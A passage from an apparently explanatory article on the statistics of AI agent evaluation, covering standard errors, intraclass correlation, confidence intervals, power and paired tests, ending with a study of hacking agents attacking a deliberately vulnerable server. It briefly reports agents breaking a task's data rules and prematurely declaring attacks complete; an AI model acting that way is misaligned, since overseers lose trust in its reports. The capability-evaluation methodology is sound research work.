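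An agent whose results vary less between runs can still have a less precise score. Devstral-2 with nano-agent scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which gives a W of about 0.06 and a B of about 0.17. After ten runs, its standard error for new tasks is 1.9 points, larger than DeepSWE-preview's. Devstral-2 solves many tasks almost always and others almost never, so its score depends more on which tasks the benchmark contains.

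### Why the runs can't be pooled

Mustahsan and colleagues give the standard error of a score P from n tasks with m runs each as √(P(1 − P)/(nm)), which treats all the runs as independent results. For the 5,000 runs of DeepSWE-preview, this comes to 0.7 points. That is too large for the benchmark's own tasks, where the correct value is 0.5 points, and much too small for new tasks, where it is 1.6 points. Since P(1 − P) equals B + W, the formula divides B by the total number of runs. For new tasks, B should be divided only by the number of tasks, because repeating a task doesn't add a new one.

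Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the error with simulated data in which an agent attempts each of twenty tasks twenty times. The correct standard error for new tasks is 0.073, but pooling the 400 runs gives 0.025. With a hundred runs per task, the pooled figure would fall to about 0.011, while the correct standard error would hardly change.

Mustahsan and colleagues don't seem to have used the pooled formula for their own results. They ran GPT-5 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants whose questions require reasoning, web searches and other tools. It answered correctly 44.2% of the time, with a published 95% interval of 28.1% to 60.4%. That interval matches the variation between the 26 questions. The pooled formula would have given 41.8% to 46.6%, about a seventh of the width. Later in the paper they give the correct formula, which has two terms,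 and warn against pooling individual trials. An evaluator who copied only the earlier, pooled formula would report an interval that is far too narrow.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the between-task share of the total variance:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if the agent has the same success probability on every task and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. It is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in the example above. On the 26 GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, both with web search.

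When a score is used to estimate performance on new tasks, extra runs can remove at most a fraction 1 − ICC of its single-run variance. On these questions, that limit is 70% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5.

Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to judge whether an improvement is real, writing that "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves." GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 6.6%, and they take GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that this gain is genuine.

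This rule fails in simple cases. Suppose an agent solves the same half of the tasks on every run and never solves the rest, so its ICC is 1. A new version solves every task 90% of the time. Its average has risen by 40 percentage points, but its ICC is 0 because its success probability no longer differs between tasks. Some users might prefer the old version if they need only the tasks it never failed, but that doesn't make the gain in the average doubtful.

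The published results also contradict the rule. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark in which the agent must combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 with web search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5%. The rule would reject this improvement because GPT-5 had the lower ICC, 0.496 against 0.735. But with 64 runs per question, random variation between runs gives each score a standard error of only about half a point, which is far too small to explain a 14-point lead on these questions. It is less certain that GPT-5 would keep its lead on other questions, and judging that requires the standard error of the difference rather than the ICC.

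The agent's runs didn't become more consistent, even where the ICC rose. Calculated from the published figures, W on the GAIA questions was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. The average probability that two runs of the same question give different results is 2W, or about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was highly consistent because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher because B grew even more than W, from 0.019 to 0.160.

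The usual interpretation of the ICC comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers want to know how well one measurement distinguishes between patients. In an agent benchmark, the tasks take the place of the patients. A high ICC therefore means that a single run distinguishes well between easy and hard tasks, not that it distinguishes well between better and worse agents. Adding trivial and impossible tasks would raise the ICC even if the agent didn't change. Someone who wants a consistent agent can look at W or pass^k directly.

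Estimates of the ICC also tend to be too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the 26 questions, the estimate fell steadily from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate B from the variance of the observed success rates, which also includes W/m. With two runs, W/m adds about 0.02 to the estimate of B, roughly as much as the true B itself, which is enough to account for the whole decline. An evaluator with few runs should subtract W/m from the variance before calculating the ICC.

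### Tasks that come in groups

The two-level formula assumes that tasks are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. If six tasks in a hacking benchmark depend on the same weakness in one program, an agent that can exploit it may solve all six, and an agent that can't will solve none. The six tasks then provide little more information than one.

*Clustered standard errors* allow for this. For each group, the evaluator adds up the differences between the task scores and the overall average. The next steps are to square each group's sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks:

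clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (score − average))²)

Positive and negative differences within a group tend to cancel before the squaring if the scores are unrelated, but if the scores rise and fall together, the differences add up to a large sum, which makes the standard error large. Repeated runs are a special case in which each task is a group of m runs, and the result is nearly the same as dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by √n.

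The correction can be large. Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The clustered one was three times as large (1.34 against 0.44). It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

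Even a weak resemblance between tasks in the same group can noticeably increase a score's standard error if the groups are big. Qiu (2026) points out in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. Across 129 agents with published results, differences between projects accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance. Under a standard formula from survey research, groups of g tasks multiply the variance of the score by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance between groups. With 12 equal projects of about 42 tasks each, the factor is 2.4, which makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large.

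For DeepSWE-preview, this raises the standard error from 2.1 points to about 3.3 with one run per task, and from 1.6 to about 3.0 with ten. These figures are rough because the projects actually differ in size and this agent's share may not be the median. They apply to estimates of how the agent would do on software projects outside the benchmark, and repeated runs barely reduce the uncertainty of those estimates.

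Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and calculated a 95% interval by resampling whole projects. Such an interval should contain the true score in 95% of repetitions. It did in 91% when the tasks came from eight projects, 53% when they came from two, and none when they came from one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

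To correct for this, Qiu takes ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. This brought the share of 95% intervals containing the true score back to 94–95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with one project. It worked less well for pass@16 on a set of school mathematics problems, where the share was only 76% in the hardest case.

### Intervals for a handful of runs

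A *95% confidence interval* is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Penetration-testing studies often have too few results for this approximation. If an agent fails all ten runs of a task, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 0%. If it succeeds in one of the ten, the interval extends from −9% to 29%.

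Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success probability. The 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow. Miller recommends the usual interval for benchmarks with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many are enough. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no threshold and argue that better methods are just as easy to use for a benchmark of any size.

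The *Wilson interval* remains useful when the observed success rate is 0%. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so at 0% it gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's method instead calculates a standard error for each possible true rate p, and includes p in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors of p. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval extends from 11% to 60%. A true rate of 60% has a standard error of 15.5 percentage points, so the observed 30% is just within the limit.

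In AISI's simulated network attack, the early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and the later one finished 6 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the early checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the later one, and they overlap between 31% and 60%. The intervals describe success on that network only, because all the runs used it. Runs on a single network give no estimate of how much success rates vary between networks, so no formula can extend the result to others.

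The limits on the success probability also give limits on pass@k for a single task, because pass@k always rises with the success probability. For 3 successes in 10 runs, putting 11% and 60% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives a pass@5 between 43% and 99%, so the point estimate of 92% is very uncertain.

*Bayesian intervals* start from a prior, which describes how plausible each success probability was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in m runs, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + m − c, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. It runs from 11% to 61% for 3 successes in 10 runs and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, almost the same as Wilson's intervals. Bayesian intervals have a more direct interpretation because, if the prior was reasonable,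 the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

### No successes in ten runs

When an agent fails every run, the evaluator needs an upper limit on its success rate. An agent with success probability p fails ten runs in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 26%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit after ten failures is therefore 26%. The Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is similar, at 24%.

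In a test for a dangerous capability, a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of 26%, which would give an attacker a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5). Ruling out success rates above 5% takes 59 consecutive failures, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. These limits assume independent runs under fixed settings.

### Few tasks with several runs each

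The Wilson interval works for repeated runs of one task, or for a single run of each of many independent tasks. It doesn't work when several tasks are each run several times, because using the total number of runs as the sample size would again pool runs from different tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts ten practice machines five times each. It succeeds 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 times on the first five machines and never on the others, so its pass@1 is 34%. As an estimate of the agent's success rate on these ten machines, that score has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 41%. As an estimate for new machines, it has a standard error of 13.7 points, because the success rates on the ten machines have a standard deviation of 43 points. Student's t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating that standard deviation from only ten machines. It replaces the multiplier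 1.96 with 2.26, which gives an interval of 3% to 65%.

The second interval is worth reporting, although the t-interval is approximate here because half the machines have a success rate of zero. Without the interval, readers might treat the 34% as exact. A range from 3% to 65% at least shows them how little they can conclude from ten machines. Some statisticians would still leave it out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package, evalstats, that does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

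In a Bayesian analysis of such data, giving each task its own uniform prior can bias the average score. After ten failures on a task, this prior puts the task's expected success rate at 8%. If an agent fails all ten runs on each of 40 tasks, the average over the tasks is also 8%, with an interval of about 6% to 11%. That interval excludes a success rate of zero, even though all 400 runs failed. Averaging over the tasks narrows the interval but doesn't cancel the small biases, because they are all in the same direction.

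A *hierarchical model* avoids this by estimating from the data how much tasks differ. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues propose for grouped questions, the agent has an unknown overall success rate, and each group has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall one. A second unknown number sets how widely the groups' rates vary. The model can be applied to repeated runs by treating each task as a group and each run as a question. A computer draws many candidate values for the two unknown numbers, gives more weight to those that make the observed counts more likely, and calculates the interval from the weighted results.

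In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with few grouped questions, only the Bayesian method produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should. Intervals from clustered standard errors contained it too rarely. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from exactly the model and priors that it assumes. With data from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the usual interval, especially when there were few questions.

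Results with partial credit, such as the number of steps an agent completes in a network attack, need a different distribution. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) extend the Bayesian calculation from success and failure to any number of outcome categories, each with its own weight in the score. They also suggest choosing an interval width in advance and adding runs until the interval is that narrow.

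### A model results line

Miller recommends printing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside each score. Mustahsan and colleagues add the number of trials, the model version, its settings and the scoring method. An interval also needs a statement of which question it answers, because the two can differ by a factor of three or more. For DeepSWE-preview, a complete line would be:

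DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, run at temperature 1.0, had a Pass@1 of 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 projects. The agent ran 10 times on each task, and automated tests scored the runs. The 95% interval for its score on these 500 tasks is 33.3% to 35.5%. For new tasks, the 95% interval is 31.3% to 37.5%, assuming that tasks are independent.

For the later Mythos Preview checkpoint, where there is only one task, the line is shorter:

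A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network, in 6 of 10 runs. Only runs that completed every step counted as successes, so its pass@1 was 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 83%. Because all 10 runs used this one task, the interval applies only to this network and does not estimate the success rate on others.

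## How many runs are needed to compare two agents

If an agent scores 31% on a benchmark and a revised version scores 33%, the two-point gap may come from the revision or from luck. The number of runs needed to tell depends on how much scores vary between runs, how small a gap matters, and how often the evaluator is willing to be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends calculating this number before running anything.

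### From the size of the gap to the number of passes

Suppose two agents each make m passes through the same benchmark, and the score of a single pass has standard deviation σ for both. Each agent's average then has variance σ²/m. The errors in the two averages are independent, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/m and standard error σ√(2/m).

An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm calls the difference real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. The *power* of a comparison is the chance that it detects a real gap. For a power of 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. The true gap Δ must therefore be at least 2.80 standard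 errors, which gives:

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their ten-pass experiment on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of passes each agent needs, rounded up.

| True gap (points) | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
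| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of passes needed. Higher power also requires more passes. At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point gap 95% of the time takes 15 passes instead of 9. The smallest numbers in the table apply only if the evaluator already knows σ from earlier work, because σ can't be estimated from a single pass.

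With one pass each and a σ of 1.5, the comparison would detect a true two-point gap only 16% of the time, and the better agent would get the lower score 17% of the time. The observed gap would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result would be at least twice the true gap. Finding no significant difference in such a comparison is no evidence that the agents are equally good.

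These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because σ measures how much the score changes when the same tasks are run again. A claim that one agent is better at such tasks in general is less certain, because its advantage may vary from task to task, and repeated passes don't reduce that variation. Suppose the difference between the agents' success probabilities has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. Over 500 tasks, this alone gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so even unlimited passes couldn't reliably detect a general advantage smaller than 2.5 points.

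*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimates the smallest average gain that could be detected in a study where language models revised their own scaffolds. Across 27 separate series of revisions, the gain from the first scaffold to the last had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the smallest detectable average gain was about 6.5 points. If a scaffold's score varies by about 4 points between runs, unlimited reruns of every scaffold would lower this limit only to about 5.9 points. If the score varies by 8 points, they would lower it to 2.1, so it is worth measuring the variation between runs before deciding whether to pay for more.

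### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

Evaluators who want to generalise to new tasks should add more tasks before adding more repeats. The variance of a score is B/n + W/(mn), where B is the between-task variance, W the within-task variance, n the number of tasks and m the runs per task. If the total number of runs, mn, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as n grows.

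Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. If the between-task variance is 0.20 and the within-task variance is 0.04, for instance, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 tasks and 14.2 points with 10. The exact ratio of the variances hardly matters, because the reduction is still 65% when they are equal.

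The same reasoning favours 400 tasks with one run each, if that many exist. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives this result for coding tasks that a program can rewrite into many equivalent versions, so each new version takes almost no work to make. But a new hacking target usually takes a person considerable work to build. An evaluator who wants pass^k also still needs repeated runs, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is on a given task.

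Hacking benchmarks with 5 to 40 targets have so few tasks that, once all are used, only repeated runs can reduce the error further. The next table shows the smallest gap between two agents that a comparison would detect 80% of the time. It assumes a within-task variance of 0.11, as for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, and again a standard deviation of 20 points in the agents' difference across targets.

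| Targets | These targets, 5 runs each | These targets, 10 runs each | New targets, 5 runs each | New targets, 10 runs each | New targets, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 points | 19 points | 36 points | 31 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 9 points | 18 points | 16 points | 13 points |
| 40 | 9 points | 7 points | 13 points | 11 points | 9 points |

These are rough planning figures, and the 25 points for new targets in the first row is too optimistic. Five targets are too few to estimate the variation between targets well, and allowing for that raises the figure to about 34 points. A benchmark of this size can show that one agent is far better than another but can't detect a moderate improvement. With 200 runs per agent, an evaluator could detect a general gap of 13 points using 40 targets with 5 runs each, compared with 16 points using 20 targets with 10 runs each.

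If only the benchmark's own targets matter, some need more repeats than others. Suppose an agent always or never succeeds on 10 of 20 targets and succeeds half the time on the other 10. Repeating the first ten adds nothing, and moving their runs to the other ten halves the variance. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which targets are which, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a pilot of a few runs on every task and then assigns the rest by a rule fixed in advance. The ideal rule, Neyman allocation, gives each task runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. But a pilot of three runs can mislead. If the agent has a 0.1 probability of success on a target, it will fail all three pilot runs 73% of the time. If that target then gets no more runs, its recorded success rate stays at zero.

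Adding tasks also helps less when the claim is about a backbone model rather than an agent. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, as the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all similar conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models considered apart from their scaffolds. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for models by at most 0.10. The nine benchmarks that they describe in most detail used only two or three scaffolds each, so the models' ranks depended heavily on which scaffolds were used. An evaluator who wants to rank models therefore needs to test them with more scaffolds.

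### Comparing the agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes less. An evaluator can use this by calculating the difference between the agents' scores on each task, then the standard error of those differences.

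Suppose a second agent also attempts the ten practice machines from the earlier example five times each:

| Machine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 each | 17 of 50 |
| Second agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 each | 22 of 50 |

The second agent leads by 10 points. When the two scores are used to estimate performance on new machines, their standard errors are 13.7 and 14.5 points, and treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of 20 points. The ten per-machine differences vary much less, and their average has a standard error of only 4.5 points. The 95% interval, based on the t-distribution, is −0.1 to 20.1 points. It includes zero, so the lead just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

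If both agents' scores vary equally across tasks, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between their scores. Miller reports a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half. The reduction requires no extra runs, but it applies only to conclusions about new tasks. For a fixed set of tasks, the remaining error comes from chance in each agent's runs, which is unrelated between the two agents, so pairing does not reduce it.

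It isn't always clear whether a published paired error applies only to the tasks tested or also to new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu report that further training raised a model's score on 104 banking-support tasks by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Without pairing, the two scores' standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points would combine to 4.5. But with 20 runs per task, random variation between runs would by itself give an error of about 1.2, so the published figure seems to describe only the gain on these 104 tasks. The error for new tasks must be larger, because the gain varied across tasks, with 69 improving and 28 getting worse.

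For a single run of each task, the standard paired test is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the tasks where both agents succeed or both fail. If only the first agent succeeds on a tasks and only the second on b tasks, the test statistic is:

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

The statistic is significant at the 5% level if it is above 3.84. Suppose two agents attempt the same 40 targets, and 2 are solved only by the first agent and 8 only by the second. The second agent leads by 15 points, but the statistic is only 2.5, and two equally good agents would split those 10 targets at least this unevenly 11% of the time. If the agents disagree on just five targets, equally good agents would still produce a 5–0 split, in one direction or the other, 6% of the time, so the exact version of this test can never give a significant result on a benchmark with five targets and one run each.

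McNemar's test is unsuitable for repeated runs because it requires exactly one result per agent and task. Entering all 50 runs per agent would treat the ten machines as 50 separate ones. Reducing each machine to "solved at least once" would meet the requirement, but it would compare pass@5 instead of pass@1 and discard most of the data.

A *paired bootstrap* keeps each task's repeated runs together. *RRSI* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own scaffolds, draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both agents' scores on the drawn tasks. It does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the score differences as the interval. It resamples whole tasks because resampling single runs would amount to pooling them.

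For the ten machines, the bootstrap interval is about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero, unlike the t-interval. Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow when there are few tasks, so the wider t-interval is safer here.

### Many comparisons and early stopping

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. An evaluator who tests ten useless changes to a scaffold in independent experiments has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference and a 22% chance of at least one significant improvement. The same problem arises when someone looks for individual tasks that changed. Milletarì and Kundu found significant changes on 10 of 98 retail tasks, and chance alone could have produced up to about five.

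The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values, the probabilities of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agents were equal. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Any correction increases the number of runs needed. With five comparisons, Bonferroni lowers the significance level to 1%, and Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point gap then takes 14 passes through the benchmark instead of 9. The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator tried, including unpublished ones.

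An evaluator who checks the result after every batch of runs and stops once it is significant is also making many comparisons. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator checks at ten equally spaced points, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. With no limit on the number of runs, a significant result is certain to appear eventually. *CELEUS* (2026) describes *anytime-valid* methods, which produce intervals wide enough to remain correct whenever the evaluator stops. Without such methods, the evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand, or plan a few checks and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm between them.

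It is less risky to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from AISI that stops testing an item or group of items when the interval around its score is narrower than a chosen width, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, the program would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

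Those trials used written questions and writing tasks, which are far more numerous than hacking targets. At the default interval width of 5 points, estimating a success probability of 0.5 on a single target would take nearly 1,900 runs. Early stopping is also especially risky in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a series of failures produces a narrow interval near zero before a rare success appears. Pilditch's program therefore treats the interval as five times its real width when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

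### Fifty-two runs of each agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, examined what these calculations mean for a team that cares about one task of its own. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tried to improve it. In up to 40 experiments, the agent could train the program on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check its progress on another 100,000 from 2006. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million other 2006 flights that no agent had seen.

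The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148. The AUC can show small differences that a pass or fail result would hide. Scoring on the million flights keeps the error to about 0.0005.

In their first study, they ran six scaffolds three times on each of six models. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold's average was about as large as the gap between the best and worst run of a single scaffold. On the other two models, the gap between scaffolds was larger because one scaffold had used little of its computing budget. In the second study, they ran three scaffolds that had scored well 52 times with each of two models, under fixed settings. They excluded 10 of the 312 runs from the results for breaking the task's data rules.

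| Scaffold | Backbone model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| pi | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The six averages span 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same agent. To see what a smaller study would have found, the researchers compared every possible set of three runs from one agent with every possible set of three from another agent that used the same model. The agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, so for at least one pair a three-run test is little better than tossing a coin.

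The researchers estimated how many runs a reliable comparison would take using 16σ²/Δ², which is the earlier formula with 15.7 rounded up. Detecting the largest gap in the table would take about 20 runs per agent, but those two agents differ in both model and scaffold. Detecting the largest gap between two scaffolds would take about 66 runs per agent with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash, and 39 with a larger model from a later experiment. These figures may be too low, since the researchers picked the largest gaps after seeing the data. They recommend choosing in advance the smallest difference that would change a decision, and planning enough runs to detect it.

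A hundred runs per agent is far fewer than the 4,500 runs in the nine passes needed for a two-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment's main limitation is that it covers only one task. It shows how much repeated attempts at that task vary, but the agents could rank differently on another.

### Keeping the best of three outputs

The team may not need to know which agent is better on average if it only wants one good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also calculated what would happen if a team ran an agent three times, rejected any program that broke the rules and kept the one with the best score on the 2006 flights available to the agents. The median AUC on the unseen flights rose from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain of 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). That gain is larger than any gap in the table between two scaffolds with the same model. Ten attempts raised the median to 0.7548.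 At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost $8, not counting the work of checking for violations.

The team can choose an output from so few runs because it can measure each finished program almost exactly. Scores on the visible flights ranked an agent's programs in nearly the same order as scores on the unseen flights, with a correlation of 0.99. A program that scores well is therefore good on such flights, even if the agent that wrote it was lucky. But comparing two agents requires estimating their average results, and three programs are too few to estimate an average well, even when each is scored precisely.

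The researchers designed this policy after scoring the runs, so they did not test it prospectively. The gain also shrank to 0.0022 on flights from 2007. Like pass@k, the policy is useful only when someone can recognise the best output.

### When runs are expensive

A serious comparison on a large benchmark can cost more than many research groups can afford. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the two models they ran themselves, or about 44 hours per benchmark pass. At that rate, detecting a two-point gap between two agents takes nearly 800 GPU-hours, and detecting a one-point gap takes over 3,000. Bjarnason and colleagues concede that cost is a valid concern but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Their argument is plausible for a company choosing an agent for thousands of users, but less so for a student testing a minor idea.

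Large differences take fewer runs to detect, and one pass per agent is enough for a 10-point gap on those 500 tasks. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated marketplace, the choice of model accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final scores over ten runs per model, so the broad groups in its ranking are unlikely to result from a few lucky runs. The high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for pairs of model and scaffold also comes from leaderboards whose models differ widely in ability. Agents that perform about equally well are the hardest to rank, but mistakes in their order usually matter least.

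An evaluator who can afford to repeat only some runs can measure the noise in those and apply the estimate to the rest. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running all 32 of its combinations of benchmark, agent and method three times would have cost about $7,500. It ran the eight baselines and nine of the other 24 combinations three times each, and the remaining 15 once. The nine were a check on the assumption that a new method's results vary about as much as its baseline's. This approach is much better than having no estimate of the noise, but a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain.

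Dropping weak candidates early also saves runs, leaving the rest of the budget for the leaders. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, cautions that comparing two closely matched models may still require almost the whole benchmark. The early leaders will also be ahead partly by luck, so the final comparison should use new runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, for example, chose three scaffolds from the first study and ran them again from scratch in the second.

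## Which runs count in a trial of hacking agents

Every calculation so far has started from a number of successes and a number of runs. To get those numbers, an evaluator has to decide which attempts count as runs and which endings count as successes, and these decisions can change a result much more than chance does. If a provider's servers fail halfway through an attack, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out. If an agent gets the right answer in a way that the task forbids, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the run as a success.

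In the preprint *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Erdem, an independent researcher working alone, ran four hacking agents 100 times each against one practice target. The agents' underlying models were already old when the trial ran in March 2026, and three of the four are small, so the success rates are a poor guide to what hacking agents can do today. The study is more useful as a record of what can go wrong in a trial, because Erdem published all 400 logs and described the mistakes in detail.

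### Four hundred attacks on one target

The target was a rented cloud server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with a flaw that exposed the database, a remote-login service with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of login details. All four agents used the same scaffold, which carried out the model's commands, returned the output and stopped after 25 steps. A run was a full success if the agent exploited all three services.

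| Backbone model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% Wilson interval | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77% to 91% | 8 gave up within three steps, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51% to 70% | Provider errors cut 39 short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46% to 65% | 23 reached the step limit, 21 declared the attack complete too early |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 18% to 34% | 52 declared the attack complete too early, 20 gave up within three steps, 3 reached the step limit |

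These figures depend heavily on the definition of success. Erdem counted the file server as exploited once the agent had obtained a file list that included the one with the login details. The Gemini agent listed that file in 85 runs, downloaded it in 32 and read it in only 2, while the GPT-4o-mini agent read it in 52. If a full success had required reading the file, the two agents could have had at most 2 and 52 full successes, respectively. Both definitions are defensible, since listing the files proves that the server is open and reading one proves that an attacker would learn something. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can therefore determine which agent scores higher.

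### The steps of a trial

An evaluator can prevent or detect most such problems by working through these steps:

1. Write down the settings for every agent, including the exact model version, temperature, prompts, length of history, limits on time and steps, and number of runs.
2. Define success, list the methods that are out of bounds, and decide which endings will lead to a repeat, an exclusion or a failure.
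3. Test the scorer with a known solution, which should pass, and with an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Then run a small pilot and look into any surprising results.
4. Before each run, restore the target to its original state, plant a new flag, and clear the agent's memory and everything its tools have saved.
5. Run the agents in random order on the same machines, instead of finishing one agent before starting the next.
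6. Save the full trajectory of every run, with the requests actually sent to the model, all error messages and the times.
7. Record how each run ended, and record separately whether it succeeded.
8. Read the logs of successes as well as failures.
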